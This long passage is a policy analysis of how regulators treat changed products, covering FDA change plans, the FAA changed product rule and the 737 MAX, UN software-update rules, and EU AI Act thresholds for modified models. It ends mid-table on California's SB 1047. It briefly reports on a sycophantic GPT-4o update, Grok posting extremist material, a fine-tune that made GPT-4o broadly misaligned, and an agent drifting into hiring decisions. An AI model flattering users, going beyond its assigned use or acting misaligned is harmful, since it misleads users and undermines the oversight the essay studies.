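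A change plan would suit the landlords' assistant fairly well. The property company could list monthly revisions to the system prompt, additions to the store of leases, and a Polish version. Its protocol might be to test each change on 500 past tenant requests, with a rule that the assistant must never offer more compensation than the lease allows. Following UpDoc's example, the company could also have ordinary code calculate the compensation and use the language model only to collect the facts and write the letter. A regulator could approve all this once, because the assistant has a limited purpose and the company knows roughly what it will want to change.

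A plan for GPT-4o would have been much weaker. Early in 2025 OpenAI could have listed "improvements to personality" as a planned modification, and its protocol would have contained the tests it then thought relevant. The April update generally did well on those tests, so the plan would probably have allowed it. Hall Render sees a similar difficulty with generative medical devices, whose makers may be unable to specify changes to models, prompts and retrieval in advance. A general model also has no stated purpose narrow enough to show when a change has gone too far. A mistake by UpDoc is a wrong dose, but a general chatbot can fail in ways that nobody has written a test for.

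The scheme is least suited to unplanned changes by other parties. A change plan is an arrangement between the FDA and the firm that applied for clearance. Somebody who downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it hasn't applied for anything and may not know that a plan exists. Device law partly addresses this, since a firm that significantly changes the performance or intended use of another company's finished device takes on a manufacturer's duties. That rule suits businesses that rebuild hospital equipment, because they have premises and customers an inspector can visit. It would be much harder to apply to the Qwen derivatives that people post to Hugging Face every day, many with no stated purpose.

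### The AI Now Institute's case for the FDA model

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation often critical of large technology companies, finds the FDA's example more encouraging than Carpenter and Ezell do. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) grew out of a meeting of former officials, doctors, lawyers, computer scientists and journalists. AI Now neither endorses nor rejects a new agency, and it calls "an FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor. It recommends applying selected FDA methods at particular points in the chain from model to product.

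AI Now thinks the methods transfer best to the finished application, where testers know what the product is for and can check whether it works. It doubts that they suit foundation models, because nobody can list all the uses and harms in advance, and suggests borrowing from financial regulation for these models. It would still require developers to document their models and training data so that others could evaluate the applications. The FDA's paper two years later describes a similar arrangement, with tests of the finished device and master files for models. The main difference is that the FDA's files would be voluntary.

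AI Now also values the FDA for the knowledge it forces companies to produce. The institute cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Drug companies must show that a product has some benefit, whereas AI policy has concentrated on harm. An official who asked the property company for evidence that its assistant answers tenants correctly would learn something useful even if the assistant changed the following month.

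That benefit doesn't depend on a perfect definition of the product, which is an advantage over the case for approval as a safety guarantee. But the application also changes fastest, so an approval of it goes out of date sooner than an approval of the weights. AI Now acknowledges this problem, contrasting a drug, "a fixed object", with AI systems that need continuing checks. It finds that the FDA is strongest before a product goes on sale and much weaker afterwards.

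In its 2026 paper the FDA considers the opposite emphasis for generative devices, accepting more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring later. The monitoring would include repeated tests and clinicians' reviews of samples of real conversations. Innolitics, a consultancy whose clients would save money under this approach, welcomes the idea, arguing that a study before launch measures a single version of a model that is months out of date. Lenz reports that the device centre has been reluctant to make this trade, although earlier guidance allowed it. Manufacturers would have less reason to cooperate once the FDA let them sell, so the agency would need a way to make them keep monitoring, such as a clearance that lapses if they stop reporting.

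## How aircraft and car regulators handle modified products

Aviation regulators also have to compare new versions with approved ones, often over much longer periods than the FDA does, because manufacturers keep modifying successful aircraft designs for decades.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate, and every aircraft the manufacturer sells has to match that design. A manufacturer that wants to alter the design applies for an amended type certificate. A downstream modifier, such as a company that installs its own cockpit display in another manufacturer's aircraft, needs a supplemental type certificate. To get one, it must show the FAA that its change meets the safety standards.

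### The changed product rule

The FAA keeps raising its safety standards, so it has to decide which ones apply when a manufacturer changes an old design. Applying current standards to the whole aircraft would make small improvements very expensive, but a manufacturer judged by the original standards could avoid decades of safety rules by continuing to modify the same design. The FAA adopted the changed product rule in 2000 because, according to the Department of Transportation, the industry was producing fewer completely new designs and more products with several changes to approved designs.

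Section 21.101 of the federal aviation regulations, whose current text is in *Changes to Type Certificates* in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), normally requires an applicant to show that a change, and the areas it affects, meet the standards in force on the date of application. The applicant may use older standards if the change isn't significant, or for areas where a newer standard would be impractical or add little to safety. A change is automatically significant if the aircraft no longer has the same general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind its certification no longer hold.

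A still larger change, which the FAA calls substantial, needs a new type certificate. The eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate* requires one when a change in design, power, thrust or weight is so extensive that the FAA would have to do an almost complete investigation of the aircraft's compliance.

| Size of change | How the FAA recognises it | What the applicant has to do |
|---|---|---|
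| Minor | It has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability or anything else that bears on airworthiness | Follow a method the FAA accepts, sometimes without submitting data first |
| Major but not significant | It has such an effect, but the configuration, construction and assumptions still hold | Show that the change and affected areas meet the standards, which may be older ones |
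| Significant | The configuration, construction or assumptions no longer hold | Show that the change and affected areas meet current standards, with some exceptions |
| Substantial | Almost all the original compliance work would need repeating | Apply for a new certificate and show that the whole aircraft meets current standards |

Whether a change is substantial depends on how much of the old evidence the regulator can still use. This standard would suit AI better than one based on how much computing the modification used. If a change to the landlords' assistant meant repeating nearly every test, the regulator could treat the result as a new product, even if the change used little computing.

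In 2012, the FAA narrowed the rule's wording. The 2000 version required applicants to show that the "changed product" complied, and the new version replaced that phrase with "change and areas affected by the change". The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) explains that the rule was always meant to assess the change and its effect on the product, without certifying the entire product again.

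### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the original 737 in 1967. In June 2012 Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX as the fourth generation of the same aircraft, and in March 2017 the FAA issued an amended type certificate. A Lion Air MAX crashed shortly after take-off from Jakarta in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after leaving Addis Ababa the following March. The crashes killed 346 people, and authorities around the world grounded the aircraft, according to DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification*.

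The FAA then asked a team from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine how it had certified the flight control system. The team, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, published its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

The size and position of the new engines changed the way the aircraft handled. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s (FAA, *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report*, 2022). MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, without a command from the pilots. Boeing first designed it for tight turns at high speed. During flight tests, the aircraft also handled unacceptably when near a stall, so Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds.

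Boeing did not update the safety assessment to cover this extension. The assessment covered revision C of the software requirements, which contained only high-speed values. Boeing added the low-speed values in revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of the software after revision C. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case and that the assessment needed no revision.

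MCAS relied on sensors that measured the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The sensors were the same as on the previous 737, and adding MCAS didn't affect them, so under the changed product rule they were neither a change nor an area affected by one. But they affected MCAS, and investigators suspected that in each crash a single faulty sensor had led MCAS to push the nose down. The review team recommended that certification also cover "areas affecting a change".

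An AI regulator could make the same mistake with the landlords' assistant. Suppose some leases in its document store list the wrong deposit, and a clerk corrects the figure before any money is paid. The company then adds a tool that pays refunds automatically, so tenants with those leases get the wrong amount. A review limited to the tool and whatever it affects would miss the error, because the store hasn't changed and the tool doesn't affect it.

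Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds if MCAS activated by mistake. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees a second, or about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, which Boeing thought a pilot could overcome. A pilot who took eight seconds would face about 2.2 degrees. The four-second figure came from guidance for test pilots, who know which failure is coming. The review team found no studies to support the guidance, and pointed to NASA research in which airline pilots took substantially longer.

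A faulty sensor could also set off other cockpit warnings at the same time. Boeing reused its earlier assumptions about how crews would handle a bad reading and didn't fully assess the crew's workload with MCAS added. The company also removed information about MCAS from the draft crew manual, so the FAA board that decided on pilot training was not fully aware of the function.

Boeing's analysis of sensor failures also shows a risk of the worst-case testing proposed for AI models. The analysis considered one combination, in which one sensor gave no reading and the other gave a wrong one. Boeing had already rated that combination catastrophic, so it didn't update the analysis when it added MCAS. The review team found this inadequate for identifying the dangers of a single bad sensor. A worst case sets an upper limit on severity, but a less extreme failure may be much more likely, and a new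 function can make that failure worse.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product rule for the 737 MAX. The process worked for separate changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effects, how systems worked together, or the crew. FAA staff had no doubt that the MAX qualified as a derivative. The guidance on substantial changes focused on large structural alterations and did not count changes to software or the crew's role.

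The rule was one of several causes. Boeing had scattered its description of MCAS among revised documents for the previous 737, so FAA engineers could not easily see what the function did as a whole. Boeing's engineers didn't regard it as new, partly because a military tanker already used a version of it. The FAA had also delegated much of the checking to a unit of about 1,500 people at Boeing, while the FAA office that oversaw them had 45 staff. The FAA first kept the system safety documents related to MCAS for its own review, then delegated those as well. The review team believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. A broader rule would have helped only if the people applying it had enough time and information.

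### What Congress changed

In December 2020 the U.S. Congress (2020) responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Its main changes for modified aircraft, which the Office of Senator Cantwell's *Division V* summarises, were these:

- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that operates safety-critical flight controls without a command from the crew. A firm that knowingly withholds this can face a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.
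- The FAA must require applicants for an amended certificate to list all known new systems and planned changes in one document at the start. At several later points, it must check whether changes to a system have made it novel.
- The FAA may not delegate the review of a critical design feature until it has validated the assumptions about how people will respond, unless the task is routine.
- Applicants must assess how each significant change affects the whole aircraft, using realistic response times for pilots.
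- A manufacturer that delivers an aircraft that does not match the approved design can be fined $1 million.

Congress also told the FAA to begin rewriting the changed product rule and to consider a time limit on amending old certificates. Regulators from the United States, Europe, Canada, Brazil, China and Japan advised against a fixed limit, as did a cost-benefit study commissioned by the FAA. The FAA's *Changed Product Rule Recommendations* (2022) instead proposes comparing a changed aircraft with the originally certified design, unless the manufacturer has since shown that a later version meets every current standard. Many small changes could then together count as a substantial one. For the 737, the comparison would presumably be with the 1967 aircraft.

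The rewriting has been slow. The FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2024), which industry members largely wrote, acknowledges that the existing guidance did not foresee how far manufacturers would combine previously independent systems. The FAA's *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report* (July 2026) was still proposing definitions of "substantial change" and "affected area", along with a method for repeatedly checking which areas a change affects. The regulation in force that August still referred to "the change and areas affected by the change".

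An AI regulator could copy the requirement for a single list much sooner. A developer would submit one document listing every difference between the configuration it wanted to release and the one the regulator last tested, including changes to prompts, tools and filters. Reviewers would then at least see the changes together.

### Software updates in cars

Car manufacturers can alter vehicles after selling them by updating their software. In Europe, Japan and other places that apply the United Nations' vehicle regulations, an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021, sets the rules for later software updates.

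The regulation covers the manufacturer's procedures as well as the vehicle. A manufacturer first needs a certificate for its software update management system, meaning the procedures it uses to prepare, check, record and deliver updates. The certificate lasts for up to three years, and the authority can withdraw it. The manufacturer must also get the vehicle type approved by showing, among other things, that the car accepts only genuine updates and can recover safely if one fails.

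An identifier called the RXSWIN (RX Software Identification Number) links a vehicle's software to its approvals. The X stands for the number of another UN regulation, so R79SWIN refers to the software relevant to approval under Regulation No. 79, on steering. For each identifier, the manufacturer records the software versions before and after every update, with data for checking that nobody has altered the files. An inspector can read the identifier or the software versions through a standard socket in the car.

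Before each update, the manufacturer must assess and record whether it will affect an approved system, change a value on which an approval depends, or add a function the car lacked when the authority approved it. The manufacturer must also have a way to identify other systems that depend on the updated one. If the update affects an approval, the manufacturer has to go back to the authority. If the authority then extends the approval or issues a new one, the software gets a new RXSWIN. Other updates can go out without the authority's permission.

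Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot takes over the driving in some motorway traffic. Germany's motor transport authority approved it in December 2021 for speeds of up to 60 km/h, under Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping. Three years later, the authority approved a version for up to 95 km/h. Mercedes-Benz said that owners of cars with the earlier version could get the update over the air or at a workshop, without new parts. The manufacturer needed the authority's agreement because the update changed the approved function, whereas an update to the music player would not have needed it.

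Under this system, the authority doesn't need to agree in advance on a list of future changes, as the FDA does with predetermined change control plans. The authority relies on the manufacturer to recognise which updates matter, which OpenAI failed to do with GPT-4o in April 2025. A certified procedure would have made OpenAI record its reasons before release, and an inspector could have examined them afterwards, but neither step would have added the missing test for sycophancy.

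Version identifiers would still help officials tell which version of GPT-4o, or which Grok prompt, was in use. A developer that runs a model on its own servers could assign an identifier to each combination of weights, system prompt and safeguard classifiers, and keep a register that officials could compare with the live product. The property company would need its own identifier for the instructions and tools it adds, because the developer's identifier would not cover them. The comparison with cars and aircraft does not hold for open-weight copies, because anyone can alter them while keeping the old identifier.

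## The EU AI Act's tests for a new model and a modified system

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates an AI model separately from the product that a firm builds on it, whereas the vehicle rules start from a finished car and make one manufacturer responsible for everything in it. The Act also has separate tests for when a change to the model or the product creates new duties.

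### Two units in one product

Article 3 of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality" and is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", however the developer releases it. It defines an AI system as a "machine-based system" that works with varying levels of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as text, predictions or decisions. Under recital 97, part of the Act's preamble, a model becomes a system only when somebody adds components such as a user interface.

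The Act's definition of a general-purpose model doesn't specify what an AI model is. Sun and colleagues argue that this makes it unclear whether the Act covers some modified models and who is responsible for them.

Most duties fall on the provider, the firm that develops a model or system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. For the landlords' assistant, the developer is the provider of the model and the property company is the provider of the system. OpenAI is the provider of both a model and a system, because it trained GPT-4o and sells ChatGPT. When a company builds its own model into its own product, the model rules still apply alongside the system rules.

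A model provider has to keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training used more than 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and the provider must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed that threshold, which may be before training ends. The Commission doesn't license the model, but it can later demand changes or a recall.

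The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rule of thumb that a model is general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission allows exceptions in both directions. For example, a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training used 10^24 FLOP. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

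### Updates by the original developer

The Commission treats a model as beginning with its large pre-training run, the long run that builds its general abilities. Anything the provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release, is part of the same model's lifecycle. The Commission defines the model this broadly because developers compress models, merge their weights and train one on another's output, which makes it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins.

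On this reading, OpenAI's five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, including the sycophantic one, were all versions of one model. That would remain true even if later training used more computing than the original run. But an outsider who did the same training on the same weights could become the provider of a new model.

The original provider's existing duties, which last as long as the model does, help explain the asymmetry. The provider must keep the documentation up to date and, if the model poses systemic risk, assess the risks continuously, with fuller assessments at regular intervals and before key decisions. A new-model label would add little to those duties, whereas an outsider has none of them until it legally becomes a provider.

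### Changes by somebody else

A downstream modifier becomes the provider of a modified model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

Many modifiers won't know the original figure, because developers don't always publish it. If a modifier can't estimate the figure either, a fixed line applies:

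- For a model with systemic risk, the line is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24.
- For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

A firm that crosses the threshold by modifying an ordinary general-purpose model has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and data summary cover only the data it added. If it is based outside the EU, it may also have to appoint a representative there. A firm that crosses the threshold by modifying a systemic-risk model takes on all the systemic-risk duties and has to notify the Commission.

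It isn't always obvious who made a modification. The Commission suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor, for example when a customer fine-tunes a model through an API. If the property company fine-tunes a copy that stays on the developer's servers, the developer might therefore count as the modifier, and the result would be part of the developer's own model.

### The spring draft

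The Commission's AI Office, which supervises model providers, had proposed stricter thresholds in its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), which opened in April that year. The draft set fixed compute thresholds, regardless of the original model's size. A modifier who used more than about 3 × 10^21 FLOP would take on the ordinary duties. If the original model was already subject to the systemic-risk duties, a modifier who used more than about 3 × 10^24 FLOP would take on those as well.

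The draft applied the same thresholds to the original developer. If a developer had trained a model with 10^25 FLOP and later updated it with 5 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.05% as much, the updated model would have counted as a "distinct model" for the ordinary duties and needed its own documentation. The final guidelines dropped this test. The computing threshold for new models now applies only to downstream firms, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes.

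The final version is also more lenient towards most modifiers, because a third of the computing used to train a large model is far more than 3 × 10^21 FLOP. The Commission explains that models with more weights need more computing to train on the same amount of text. A fixed threshold would therefore apply to a firm modifying a large model sooner than to one making the same change to a small model.

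The draft also had a rule for modifications that push a model across the systemic-risk threshold. A modifier would take on the systemic-risk duties if the original training and the modification together used more than 10^25 FLOP and the modifier could reasonably know the original figure. The final section on modifiers has no such rule. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another firm adds 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, but the addition is only 22% of the original, so the second firm normally doesn't become a provider. The developer's own model is still below the threshold, so nobody has to assess the systemic risk unless the Commission intervenes. This can happen to any model whose original training used between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, because adding less than a third can take it past the threshold.

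### A worked example

For many language models, the Commission accepts a simple estimate of training computing:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters, or weights, and D is the number of tokens, the text fragments the model trains on. A model with 70 billion parameters that trained on 15 trillion tokens used about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A third of that is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

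Suppose the property company fine-tunes this model in a single pass on 20,000 letters of 500 tokens each, or 10 million tokens. That takes about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^7 = 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP, or 1/500,000 of the line. The table applies the draft and final lines to this and three larger modifications of the same model.

| New training text | Computing used | Provider under the draft (line at 3 × 10^21)? | Provider under the final rule (line at 2.1 × 10^24)? | Provider if nobody can estimate the original computing (line at 3.3 × 10^22)? |
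|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million tokens | 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP | No | No | No |
| 10 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP | Yes | No | No |
| 100 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP | Yes | No | Yes |
| 6 trillion tokens | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A developer that keeps secret how much computing it used can therefore make the rule stricter for its customers. In this example, the fallback threshold is 63 times lower than the ordinary one.

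The number of parameters, P, cancels out when the modifier trains the whole model. The ratio of new to original computing is (6 × P × d) / (6 × P × D) = d / D, where d is the amount of new text and D is the amount the developer used. The modifier therefore exceeds the threshold if it trains the model on more than a third as much text as the developer did. A firm that continues the original training on trillions of tokens in another language would exceed that threshold, but one that adapts a model to its own letters or codebase would not.

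### Why the line is so high

The Commission wanted a test that small firms could apply without running evaluations. Its guidelines describe computing as an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, but one that is reasonably easy to estimate. The Commission also drew an analogy with ordinary goods, which EU product law treats as new after important changes or overhauls but not after every repair. A modification that uses a third as much computing as the original model's training probably also uses a lot of new data, which matters for the copyright duties.

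The threshold also protects firms that build on other companies' models. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that, when the guidelines came out, a European Commission spokesperson said many EU businesses don't develop general-purpose models. The Commission's FAQ says that modifiers should become providers only in exceptional circumstances. The guidelines acknowledge that few modifications may meet the threshold today and that the rule is mainly forward-looking.

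This is reasonable for paperwork about training data, since the landlords' regulator would learn little from a second set of model documents describing 20,000 letters. It is harder to justify for dangerous behaviour. The draft assumed, without offering evidence, that no downstream modification at the time significantly changed systemic risk. The insecure-code experiment made GPT-4o broadly misaligned with far less computing than any of these thresholds.

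The Commission could still find a significant change below the one-third threshold, because the threshold is only indicative and the Commission promises to assess individual cases. But a small firm that relies on the threshold has no reason to look for such a change, and the Commission has no obvious way to learn of it.

### Safety reports under the Code of Practice

Providers of systemic-risk models can show that they comply with the Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Providers that don't sign it must show this by other means. The Code's safety and security chapter uses a different trigger from the one-third rule.

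Before releasing a model, a signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report explaining why it considers the model's systemic risks acceptable. It must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that justification. The Code's examples include a material change in what the model can do because of further training, new tools or more computation per answer. They also include changes in how products use the model, and serious incidents. If the signatory makes the change deliberately, it must finish the update before customers get the new version. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

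This trigger covers changes to scaffolding, which the one-third rule does not cover. If new settings improved a dangerous capability as much as they improved GPT-5.6 Sol's ARC-AGI-3 score, that would be a good reason to revisit a Model Report, even with unchanged weights.

But the developer decides whether a change is material, and could misjudge it, as OpenAI did with its sycophantic update. The Code focuses on severe risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, so flattery probably wouldn't have triggered a report update. The duty also doesn't apply to a firm that fine-tunes someone else's model and stays below the one-third threshold, because that firm isn't a provider and has no report to update.

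### Judging a new model by its behaviour

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, asked outside experts for advice on these definitions and says their work informed the guidelines (Joint Research Centre, 2025). One of the resulting studies, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), proposes comparing how the original and modified models behave.

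They prefer to compare capability profiles. Testers estimate each model's level in four broad cognitive domains and add up the differences, ignoring whether each is a gain or a loss. If the original scores 4, 3, 5 and 2, and the modified model scores 4.5, 3, 4.5 and 3, the distance is 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 + 1 = 2. If the regulator had set the limit at 1.5, this would be a new model. The sum is useful for products that change often because when several updates push the same capability in the same direction, their distances add up.

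Their alternative compares the two models' answers question by question on multiple-choice tests. Two good models will often agree simply because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement that testers would expect by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If both models get 90% of four-option questions right and their answers are independent, they will both be right 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and choose the same wrong answer about 0.3% of the time, so the expected agreement is about 81.3%. If they actually agree on 95% of the questions, κ is (0.95 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.73. κ is 1 when the models always make the same choices and 0 when they agree no more often than independent models would.

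Either method could catch a small fine-tune that had a large effect, and could pass one that used a lot of compute but changed little. The profile measures broad change better, and testers would already have one if regulators adopted a companion proposal for identifying general-purpose models. But it might miss the misaligned GPT-4o, because a model can keep its abilities and become more willing to misuse them. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest adding a profile of the model's tendencies, which they leave for future work.

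The study examines when a provider's new version of its own model should count as distinct. It sets no threshold, describing that as a policy choice that would need data on how many modified models each possible limit would catch. The guidelines later treated a provider's new version as part of the same model.

Testing every modified model would be a burden, so Pacchiardi and colleagues consider simpler indicators, such as the computing used for the modification or the amount and variety of new data. None works for every kind of change. Compressing a model's weights, for instance, uses almost no computing and no new data, but it can still degrade performance. They recommend experiments on the most popular modification methods. For example, researchers would compress several models to different degrees, measure how much their profiles change, and set a limit only if the degree of compression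 predicts the change.

The framework covers only changes to the weights. Better prompts, tools and scaffolding count as changes to the system, so ARC Prize would have been testing the same model with both of its harnesses.

### Substantial modification of a system

The Act regulates AI systems according to their use. Its strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, which include safety components of certain regulated products and systems for purposes listed in Annex III, such as choosing job applicants, marking students or running critical infrastructure. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets requirements on matters such as data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. For most Annex III purposes, the provider does the check itself. This isn't approval by Carpenter and Ezell's definition, because no regulator decides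 on the results before the sale.

Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Under Article 3(23), this is a change to a system already on the market or in use that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment". The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the intended purpose for which the provider assessed it. The EU's general guide to product law says a firm need not repeat tests on aspects of the product that the change doesn't affect.

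Article 25 determines who is responsible for the change. A third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. A firm also becomes the provider if it changes the purpose of a system, including a general-purpose chatbot, in a way that makes it high-risk. The landlords' assistant probably isn't high-risk while it answers tenants' letters. If the property company adapted it to rank applicants for a caretaker's job, the company would become the provider of a high-risk system, even if it didn't change the model's weights.

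CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels research centre whose members include Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, discusses a similar case. A retailer buys a system that a vendor has assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The table lists several things that might happen next.

| Change | Is it a substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The retailer uses the system to choose staff for promotion, adds their performance and attendance data, and has it analyse candidates' videos | Probably, unless the first assessment covered all this |
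| The retailer uses it for every job it advertises | Unclear, because the purpose has widened within one listed use |
| The retailer regularly retrains it on the latest year's applications | Depends on whether the first assessment planned for this, since results for some groups may shift |
| The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off, using the vendor's own settings | Unclear, because the risk can change although the code and data have not |
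| The vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer one | Depends on whether the first assessment anticipated it |

The definition has no numerical threshold that would settle unclear cases. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) gives an example in which fine-tuning cut the rate at which a model recommended urgent medical care from 29.0% to 10.8%. Even in this case, the paper leaves it to lawyers to decide whether a new assessment is needed.

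The system test can at least cover changes that the one-third rule does not. CERRE suggests that official guidance address new tools, scaffolding, rewritten system prompts that unlock abilities, and altered filters. *Update Opacity* (2026) also lists changes to the interface, instructions for users and human oversight arrangements as relevant to the assessment.

### Changes planned in advance

A provider can avoid repeated assessments by planning changes in advance. Article 43(4) expressly exempts changes to systems that continue to learn after release, if the provider determined the changes and their effect on performance at the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. The FDA's change control plans work in a similar way, but FDA officials review them, whereas a provider that assesses its own system under the Act also judges its own plan.

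The exemption gives providers a reason to describe the first assessment broadly, so that it covers later updates. Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that providers can predict those updates accurately enough. They know of no technique that limits in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour, and doubt that one will appear soon. A provider of a hiring tool could still promise that each retrained version will pass the same accuracy and bias tests before release. This would control the tested properties, but not those the provider hasn't thought of.

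Planned changes to one system can also affect another. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital that uses AI systems from different vendors. One system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set the sensitivity of its alarms on the ward afterwards. The first vendor recalibrates its system on newer patients, as its plan allows, and the system becomes more accurate for older people. The ward system now receives scores on a slightly different scale from the one its vendor tested, and its alarms may get worse. An aircraft manufacturer has to check the areas that its change affects, but in the hospital those areas are in another company's product.

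Companies may not learn of each other's changes. When a third party becomes the new provider, the original provider generally has to supply information and technical help for the new assessment, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. But CERRE finds no direct duty on the third party to disclose that it has modified the system. The original provider may have thousands of API customers and not see what they do with the system.

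Small updates can also add up to a substantial modification. CERRE wants routine updates to stay outside the rule, arguing that a strict reading would discourage firms from improving their products. Its corporate members would benefit from that, but CERRE also suggests a safeguard of periodically checking whether a series of minor updates has become a substantial modification. The FDA already tells manufacturers to do something similar by comparing a new version with the last one the agency cleared.

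### Systems that nobody has assessed

Whether a change counts as a substantial modification depends on a comparison with the system's first conformity assessment. A general-purpose chatbot that isn't high-risk has never had that assessment, so its provider can change the system prompt, connect new tools or loosen the filters without triggering the rule. The instructions that made Grok post extremist material in 2025 would not have been a substantial modification, however harmful the results, and they would not have created a new model.

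Article 25 can still apply if someone gives the chatbot a high-risk purpose, but it isn't always clear when that has happened. CERRE contrasts a recruiting tool that filters CVs through a chatbot, which is plainly high-risk, with a company that gives all its staff the same chatbot. Someone in human resources may use it to summarise CVs and then to compare candidates' skills and degrees. If that is enough to make the company a provider, many employers will become providers by accident. An AI agent, which plans and acts with little supervision, might start comparing candidates as one step in a larger task, even though nobody decided to use it for hiring.

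The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. A developer that sends some customers' requests to an updated version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, may be testing a product that isn't yet on the market or deploying a modified one. For high-risk systems, Article 60 allows real-world tests with a registered plan and the consent of the people involved. CERRE finds no equivalent for general-purpose models.

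### When the rules apply

The duties on model providers have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The rules for high-risk systems, including those on substantial modification, were due to begin applying widely in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems with purposes listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

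The Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. In June 2026, according to CERRE, the AI Office was still preparing guidance on substantial modification, so firms writing their first assessments had no official list of which changes would count as substantial.

Models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission applies that date to a model throughout its lifecycle. Since a developer's updates belong to the same model, a version of an early 2025 model released in late 2026 would seem to have the same deadline.

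## American state laws: compute thresholds and duties on developers

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that listed which altered copies of a model its original developer would be responsible for. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted since mostly ignore altered copies and impose duties on the company that trained the model.

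### SB 1047's derivatives

The final text, in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), put its main duties on the developer of a "covered model". This was a model whose training used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million at market prices for computing. From 2027 a state agency would have set the FLOP figure by regulation. The bill also defined a "covered model derivative" as any of the following:

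- an unmodified copy of a covered model;
- a copy that somebody had changed after training in a way unrelated to fine-tuning, for example by giving it tools or removing its safeguards;
- a copy that somebody had fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million;
- a copy that somebody had combined with other software.

Anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have made a new covered model and become its developer. This threshold is 30% of 10^26 operations, close to the EU's later one-third rule, but it would not have risen with the size of the original model.

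| What somebody does with a covered model | Status of the result | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Runs an unmodified copy | Derivative | The original developer |
| Connects tools or removes safeguards | Derivative | The original developer |
| Builds it into other software | Derivative | The original developer |
| Fine-tunes it for more than $10 million, below the computing line | Derivative | The original developer |
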